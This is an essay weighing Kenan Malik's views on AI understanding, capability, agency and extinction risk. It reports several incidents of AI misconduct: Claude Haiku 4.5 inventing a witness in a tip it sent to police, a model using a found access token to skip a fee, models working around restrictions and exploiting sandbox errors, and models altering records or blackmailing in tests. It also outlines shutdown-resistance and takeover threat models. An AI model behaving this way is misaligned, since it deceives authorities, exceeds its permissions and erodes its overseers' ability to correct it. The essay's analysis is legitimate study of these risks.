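That objection defeats the thought experiment, though it doesn't prove that the system understands. Functionalists argue that a system could understand, because they define a mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, all of which could exist in silicon as well as in neurons. Suppose surgeons replaced a man's neurons one by one with devices that did the same job. His behaviour would never change, and it is hard to say at which neuron he would stop meaning what he said. Critics respond with Block's case, in which the people of China phone one another in the pattern of a brain's neurons. They ask whether the country could be in pain, and intuitions differ. But functionalism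 doesn't imply that every fluent chatbot understands, because understanding also depends on what happens inside the system.

Malik and Searle also disagree about robots. Some critics proposed giving the computer a body, with cameras and arms, so that it could learn about hamburgers as children do. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach him in the room as more meaningless digits. He linked understanding to consciousness and the biological powers of the brain. Malik links it to life in a community, which a robot that grew up among people might have. Malik's argument therefore applies to machines that have never lived among us, while Searle's applies to any computer that has only its program.

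### Words and the world

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's complaint into a problem that engineers might solve. He asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read its output. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary can go from definition to definition forever without learning what any word means. In Harnad's solution, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes it, a system first learns to sort what it perceives into categories and name them. It can then combine those meanings to form new ones, such as "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes".

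Harnad was writing about programs that follow explicit rules. Large language models work with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, but Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that the same problem arises for them. They think training can solve it, because training selects internal states for the jobs they do, much as evolution selects organs. A state selected for tracking bridges can then represent bridges correctly or incorrectly. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) holds that neither training on images nor looking up documents has closed the gap between symbols and things. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues, on the contrary, that the right patterns among words are enough if those patterns have the right causes.

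Malik's own emphasis on community supports another argument that machines might mean something by their words. Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still meant elms, because other people in his community could tell them apart. In 2024 Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued that a language model's words might refer in the same way, since they come from the words of people who were talking about real things. Malik could answer that the words on a gramophone record also come from such people, and that a member of a community must also answer for what it says. This reply works well for recordings but is less convincing for systems that people question, correct and argue with every day.

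### Looking inside the models

Searle's room was a thought experiment, so he could stipulate what went on in it. Researchers can examine what goes on inside a language model through mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained model. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use findings from this field to distinguish three levels of understanding.

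At the lowest level, a model has something like concepts. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When they raised the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The pattern therefore affects what the model writes. Malik had named Claude 3 and one other AI system that March when he wrote that today's models have "negligible understanding of the real world".

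Other studies examine whether models represent facts and track how they change. Researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which *Beyond World Models* (2025) calls a landmark result. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an intermediate step that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

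At the top level, a model replaces memorised cases with a principle. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 how a small network learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. For a long time it only memorised its examples. Then it began to treat the numbers as rotations of a circle and got almost every new sum right.

These findings make "mimic" a poor description, because the models have built internal structures rather than only copying surfaces. They don't settle whether anything matters *to* a model. If understanding has to involve a feeling of understanding, as Harnad came to think, no diagram of a network will reveal it. Beckmann and Queloz also stress how unlike us the models are, with crude rules of thumb working alongside sophisticated mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by using one pathway to estimate the rough size of the sum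 and another to work out the last digit, which few people do. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as schools teach, but people misreport their own reasoning too.

Malik's 2023 claim that ChatGPT cannot grasp meanings "as humans do" is therefore still defensible. The claim that such models have negligible understanding is defensible only if he reserves "understanding" for conscious beings.

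### From meaning to ability

In his columns, Malik moves quickly between three claims: that AI lacks understanding, that its abilities are limited and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is far off, and that AI lacks agency. In November 2023, for example, he went straight from ChatGPT's poor grasp of meaning to saying that we "remain far from" AGI.

In Searle's thought experiment, the man in the room understands no Chinese but gives excellent answers. If good answers don't require understanding, then a lack of understanding doesn't limit how good they can become. Ability doesn't prove understanding either, at least in Searle's sense. Nor does understanding guarantee much ability, since a toddler understands a good deal but can do very little. Claims about what AI systems can do therefore need direct evidence of their abilities, and there is now plenty of it.

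Malik's examples from 2022 were fair at the time. ChatGPT had said that nine women could produce a baby in one month, that a kilo of beef is heavier than a kilo of compressed air, and that eating crushed glass is good for the health. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, had banned ChatGPT's answers because they were so often wrong but looked right. Malik correctly predicted that some of these problems would "be ironed out" and that the next model, GPT-4, would make fewer errors. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 40% higher than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy. But Malik had expected only "incremental improvement", and by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

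The Remote Labor Index, a broader measure that Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

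Mathematics has changed even more. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version that a computer can check. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which human mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only the year before. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps, and no fewer. Andreas Maier recounted that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. A system that only echoed what mathematicians had written would have been more likely to repeat their guess.

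None of this is yet AGI as Malik described it, a machine that can match or surpass humans at any intellectual task. Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short on most of the freelance projects. Malik was right that the ChatGPT of 2023 was not AGI, but his "far" has held up poorly, and the prediction he quoted from Grady Booch, IBM's chief scientist for software engineering, has held up worse. Booch had suggested that AGI would not happen even "in the lifetime of your children's children". In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Legg may be too optimistic, and his minimal version is a lower bar than Malik's definition. But Booch can now be right only if progress stalls soon and stays stalled for generations. Malik's remark in March 2024 that "we are a long way from" superintelligent machines looks doubtful for similar reasons.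 No machine outperforms people at everything, but AI already surpasses the best human mathematicians in parts of their field.

### AI agents and agency

The proofs and the freelance projects are not evidence of agency in Malik's sense, although the systems behind them are called agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook definition of agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt. To build one, engineers wrap a language model in a "harness", code that calls the model repeatedly, runs tools for it and returns the results. None of this requires consciousness or self-chosen goals, both of which a subject has in Malik's view.

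By one of Malik's tests, AI agents do better than beavers, which never look for a better way to build a dam. A coding agent routinely tries one approach, drops it and looks for another. But it is choosing how to reach goals that come from its training and instructions. Human goals also begin outside us, in evolution and upbringing, so the origin of a goal cannot be the whole difference. For Malik, the important difference is that people can go on to question their goals and replace them. Evidence of machine agency would have to show this ability. For example, a system might give up a goal for reasons that neither its training nor its instructions could account for. Disobedience alone wouldn't be enough, since a badly trained system can disobey too.

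### Could a machine be a subject?

In New Humanist, Malik wrote that science treats organisms as machines because, "like all machines, they lack agency and will". If machines lack agency and will by definition, an artificial subject would not be a machine, and whether anyone could make one remains an open question. If he means that no artificial device could ever have them, the claim is hard to reconcile with his materialism. He holds that some physical things, namely humans, are subjects, so he needs to explain why no manufactured thing could be one. Harnad (2003) argues in *Can a Machine Be Conscious?* that any causal physical system is a machine, so we are machines and machines can be conscious. Even Searle said that brains are machines and that they think.

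Searle excluded computers because he thought the brain had special biological powers. Malik cannot easily use this argument, because he traces the mind largely to language, history and life with others, none of which obviously requires living cells. His attack on mechanistic explanation does not justify excluding computers either, since people can create a subject without being able to explain it, as parents do.

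Malik's best reply would be that a machine has nothing at stake. It doesn't go hungry, fear death or need friends, so it has no concerns that could give it goals of its own. This is plausible for present systems, but engineers might build machines that do have something at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Tom Ziemke's suggestion that a robot with layers of bodily self-regulation could have a basis for emotion and meaning.

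Malik's premises therefore allow that an artificial subject could exist, though they give no reason to think that one does. Recognising one would be hard. Harnad argues that even if a robot behaved exactly like a person, we could never be sure that it felt anything. Language models make this harder, because a system trained on human writing will describe an inner life whether or not it has one.

### Knowledge as a commodity

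Malik also thought ChatGPT's success revealed something about people. In his 2022 column he quoted the educator John Warner, who complained that schools reward students for "regurgitating existing information". Warner suggested that if a chatbot can write grade A essays, that is mainly "a comment on what we value". In *The Ends of Education*, Malik (2022) had already quoted the Durham collier Jack Lawson, who thought that the men who did "the world's most needful work" needed knowledge most.

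Malik returned to the theme in an Observer essay of August 2025, *AI thrives where thinking is devalued*, which appears on his own website as *Knowledge Is More Than a Commodity*. He begins with a 1940 survey of children, most of whom would leave school at 14. In a single month, outside the curriculum, boys had read four to six books and girls one or two more, among them *Jane Eyre* and *Gulliver's Travels*. He then describes GAW Tomlinson, a Nottinghamshire miner who read Chaucer and Darwin half a mile underground and once let tubs of coal crash because he was absorbed in a poem. A miner who wrote his autobiography was hardly typical, and Malik concedes that there is sometimes "a whiff of a moral panic" about claims that reading has declined. Still, Tomlinson's desire to read the poem for himself helps illustrate Malik's thesis that students who treat knowledge as a commodity, valuable only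 for the grade it earns, have every reason to let a chatbot do their reading and writing.

Research on learning supports the distinction between getting an answer and knowing something. In November 2026, Education Week reported on a Stanford review that found only 52 studies among 1,686 papers that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. In *The Death of the University Degree*, Hendrick describes a trial in which Barcaui gave undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic. Those who had studied traditionally got 68.5% right, while those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5%. In a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils, those who had practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse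 in an exam without it than those who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints but withheld the answers largely removed the harm.

These studies measure AI's effect on learning, whereas Malik's thesis is about how a culture helps AI succeed. Testing it would require comparing, for instance, how students use chatbots in courses they take for the credential and in courses they take out of interest. Hendrick also reports a survey of over 95,000 students at twenty American research universities, in which 9% admitted to cheating with generative AI, including more than one in four daily AI users. People under-report cheating, but the survey gives little support to the idea that most students care only about the grade. AI also does well where people prize thinking. Few people value knowledge for its own sake more than pure mathematicians do, and some of AI's greatest successes in 2026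 came in their field.

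## Extinction warnings, human responsibility and control of AI

Malik traces students' use of chatbots to write essays to how society values knowledge, and he also traces AI's worst harms to people. In *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines*, Malik (2023) borrows the term "moral outsourcing" from the social scientist and developer Rumman Chowdhury, who uses it for the habit of blaming machines for human decisions. For example, people worry that AI will eliminate jobs, but governments and companies decide which jobs to cut.

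### The arrest of Randal Quran Reid

Malik's main example is Randal Quran Reid, a young Black man from Georgia who spent six days in jail in late 2022 over thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a man on a shop's security video. Reid later sued the sheriff and a detective, and his *Complaint for Damages* (2023) gives a fuller list of the decisions involved than Malik does. It is one side's account, though much of it draws on police and court records:

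1. The company Clearview AI built a search engine for faces from pictures across the internet. Its guidelines warned users not to rely on it alone to identify anyone.
2. The sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans, signed a contract with Clearview in 2019. The sheriff set no proper policy for using the software.
3. In July 2022 a detective was investigating people who had bought designer handbags with a stolen card. He treated the software's match as an identification, and compared the video with Reid's driving-licence photograph, but did not check where Reid had been at the time.
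4. On 18 July he swore that "a credible source" had named Reid, and did not mention the software.
5. A judge signed the warrant that afternoon.
6. Police in Baton Rouge trusted the sheriff's office and sought a second warrant, without knowing how it had identified Reid.
7. In November, county police in Georgia stopped Reid's car and arrested him, although he told them he had never been to Jefferson Parish.

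Reid got out after his family hired a lawyer, who sent the sheriff's office photographs and videos of him. Reid had a mole that the thief lacked, and the thief was at least 30 pounds heavier. The sheriff's office settled with him for $200,000 in May 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 515*.

Malik gets a few details wrong, such as which police made the arrest, but his reading fits the case well. The detective could have prevented the arrest by checking Reid's whereabouts, and his wording kept the judge from asking about the software. A deputy chief later wrote that the office had told its staff to find other evidence before seeking a warrant. New Orleans police rules state that a match alone does not justify an arrest and require other investigators to review every possible match. The software mattered because it picked out Reid, and such systems misidentify Black people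 more often than white people, but people chose to rely on it.

### A tip that nobody chose to send

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had given the model the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", and one of those pages described an unsolved killing and had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page, although the website gave no description. The model left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form, which ended up in the site's spam.

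Human decisions also contributed to the false tip. Anthropic's staff let the model act on live websites, and their instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company didn't discover the tip until 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic is responsible for the tip in roughly the way a dog's owner is responsible for a bite, and blaming Claude would be moral outsourcing.

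But a dog's owner doesn't choose the bite. Human decisions explain nearly everything that happened in Reid's case, whereas in Philadelphia nobody decided that the police should hear from an invented witness. Anthropic could say afterwards only that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content". Malik's claim that there is "no machine without a human" is true in both cases. People can be fully responsible for a harm even when the machine's behaviour partly explains it, and preventing another such harm then requires studying the machine as well.

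The tip was one of several incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In another, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic says the incidents had minimal impact and attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also reports errors in how staff set up its sandboxes, the walled-off environments where it tests models. The models used those errors but did not compromise any outside system.

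### Fear as a political tool

Malik formed his view of AI years before ChatGPT. In *The Need for an Intelligent Debate about Artificial Intelligence*, Malik (2018) discussed *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 26 researchers. In one of its scenarios, a robot cleaner slips into Germany's finance ministry, recognises the minister's face and sets off a bomb. Malik replied that if a robot could do this, so could a person, and that the real problem would be the ministry's failure to check for explosives. He argued similarly that Photoshop had been around for decades before fake videos, and that people fall for fakes largely because they accept any story that fits their worldview. He described AI as "clever bits of software" that do good or ill "depending on the humans wielding them".

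That description was fair in 2018 and still fits most fake videos, but not the Philadelphia tip, because nobody was using Claude to deceive the police.

Warnings about AI became much starker in May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a one-sentence statement. It called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Malik answered that such "fantasy fears" hide the harm AI already does through surveillance, disinformation and biased algorithms. He argued that they also distort regulation, because people come to see it as protection handed down from above rather than a way of deciding together how to use a technology. That November, he added that those with power have good reason to present existing social problems as future technological ones.

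The most original of these arguments is about secrecy. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), atomic bombs devastate the world, and a world government then brings peace without holding a vote. England's King Egbert says, "The governed will show their consent by silence." In his March 2024 column, Malik coined the term "Egbert manoeuvre" for the insistence that a technology is so dangerous that a select few must control it, beyond democratic pressure. His example was OpenAI, which had just published old emails between its founders. In one, Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk that as AI developed it would "make sense to start being less open", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup." Malik might also have quoted Sutskever's statement in the same email that sharing everything was the best strategy for the time being, for recruitment.

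Wells is an awkward example for Malik, however, because he was right about the bomb. About thirty years later, physicists built one that could destroy a city. Dictatorship was still a bad answer to that danger. Likewise, a company can use a warning to escape scrutiny even when the warning is true. Some secrecy may be justified, since few democrats would want instructions for making a nerve agent published online, but elected governments and outside inspectors should be able to see what a company keeps from the public.

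### Whose values?

Malik also objects to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend. In his November 2023 column he asks what "human values" are, who defines them and what happens when they clash. People disagree, for example, about whether to restrict free speech to protect others from online harm. He argues that algorithms are biased against minorities "precisely because they are aligned to human values", since they learn from data about a world full of discrimination.

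His question is a good one, but the argument from bias rests on a confusion between what people do and what they intend. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". It had learned this from ten years of applications, mostly from men. Amazon's engineers tried to correct it but couldn't be sure they had succeeded. The tool was badly aligned because it copied past behaviour and failed to do what its makers wanted.

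Alignment in the technical sense means getting a system to do reliably what somebody intends, whoever that is. Whose intentions should count is a separate, political question. The Philadelphia tip, with its invented witness in a murder case, would have been a failure under any answer to Malik's question, because nobody's values called for such an invention. But a system that perfectly obeyed a dictator would be technically aligned and still politically disastrous. Malik's question becomes more urgent as engineers get better at alignment, because better alignment gives more power to whoever issues the instructions.

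### The argument for extinction risk

In 2018 Malik compared apocalyptic fears about AI to belief in the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse, which people either hold or don't. But AI-safety researchers do offer an argument. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) give versions of it, which run roughly like this:

1. Companies will build AI systems that are more capable than people at most of the things that give people power, such as science, strategy and persuasion.
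2. These systems will pursue goals over long periods, because that makes them useful.
3. Nobody knows how to reliably give such a system the goals its makers intend, or to check which goals it has.
4. A highly capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction, and might succeed.
5. So people could permanently lose control to such systems, and might die out as a result.

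Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stop people from switching it off, so the fourth premise doesn't assume that machines want to live. In Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has that reason because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Malik denies the first premise, which has become much harder to deny after the progress of 2026. Some sceptics still do, including the computer scientist Cal Newport, who maintains in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create superintelligent AI. Malik doesn't appear to have written an Observer column about extinction since March 2024, and his most recent column on AI is the August 2025 essay on knowledge.

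He would probably resist the second premise too, because he doesn't think machines have agency. But the premise requires only a system that chooses actions because they lead to some result and tries another route when one is blocked. It doesn't require agency in his sense, consciousness or understanding. A chess program doesn't know it is playing chess, yet it will trap an opponent's queen and counter every attempt to free it. The Claude models that worked around restrictions were already pursuing results in this way. A system with agency in Malik's sense might be safer, since it could question a bad goal and give it up.

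Malik's question about whose values count does not affect the third premise, and the evidence for that premise is fairly strong. Anthropic researchers describe case studies in which models acted against their users' instructions, for example by altering records or hiding a code change. In earlier tests, leading models resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios, though Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those scenarios. In October 2026 the company acknowledged that alignment training alone was not yet enough.

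The fourth premise has much less evidence. A model that dodges a database fee is a long way from one that can stop its developers from switching it off. When Anthropic cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet that month, no model prevented it. Safety researchers reply that the problem may first become clear in a system strong enough to resist, when it could be too late to correct. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't tell us how likely the disaster is. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk. Such figures are judgements that nobody can yet check against a record of past cases, but even a 1% risk would be worth taking very seriously.

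### Do the warnings distract people?

Many people share Malik's worry that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who urged people in the same month as Malik's column to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five news headlines, each with a short text, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing particular outcomes or, in the later studies, how likely and how serious those outcomes would be.

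The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity for immediate harm also rose rather than fell, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third could easily be chance after correcting for the number of tests. The one result in Malik's favour came from the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after the same correction, and the third study, with 4,800 new participants, found no such drop.

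So extinction warnings don't seem to make readers care less about immediate harms, at least in the minutes after reading them. Malik's claim is also about politicians and newspapers, which have limited time and space. These experiments can't show which stories an editor drops, but he gives no evidence for that part of his claim either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction warnings have not led to sustained public mobilisation, and that people worry more when they hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, extinction warnings are a poor way to distract the public.

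### Who gains from alarm?

Malik wondered in 2023 why technology leaders kept building products that they thought might end humanity, and suggested that talk of extinction flatters their egos and helps their profits. O'Sullivan has since similarly argued, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, that technology "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. AI companies usually answer that if they stopped, less careful rivals would build it first, which is a coherent reason to continue but also a very convenient one for them.

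Profit is a poor explanation for warnings from people who have left these companies or never worked for them. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The following month Bengio, a university professor, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A company that used fear as advertising would hardly want its own staff to resign because of it. Coxon and Bengio may have gained some attention, and they may be sincerely mistaken, but they weren't protecting the companies from scrutiny.

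Malik's suspicion fits the companies better. Anthropic warned of grave dangers but proposed rules that would have left it fairly free. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the bill would not have required evaluators of AI models to have a licence, and that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

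But the people who complained that the bill was too weak were safety advocates who wanted more public control over Anthropic, the opposite of what King Egbert wanted. Alarm has also sometimes brought the companies more scrutiny. According to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), the White House now requires AI companies to report security incidents.

### Losing control without a revolt

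In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of their future without any machine rebelling. Economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. That dependence will weaken as AI takes over more of these roles. Companies and states that keep humans in charge may also lose out to rivals that don't. When people lose influence in one area, they then lose it in others, as when a company that no longer needs workers uses its wealth to influence politics. Each step could look sensible to whoever takes it, yet together they could permanently end people's say over how the world works.

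Malik could agree with much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since it is about power and institutions, and humans make the important decisions. He too feared a world "in which humans become more marginal and machines more central", though he thought people's fears of dystopia were helping to create it. But he expects technology to strengthen those who already hold power, while Kulveit and colleagues think even the powerful may lose control, because anyone who slows down will lose out to competitors.

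Kulveit and colleagues' argument also poses a problem for collective action, the remedy Malik trusts most. Durham miners had power when they went on strike because the country needed coal and could not get it without them. Workers whom nobody needs have no such power. If the argument is right, people should use their collective power over AI while they still have it. Malik could accept that advice without believing in superintelligent machines.
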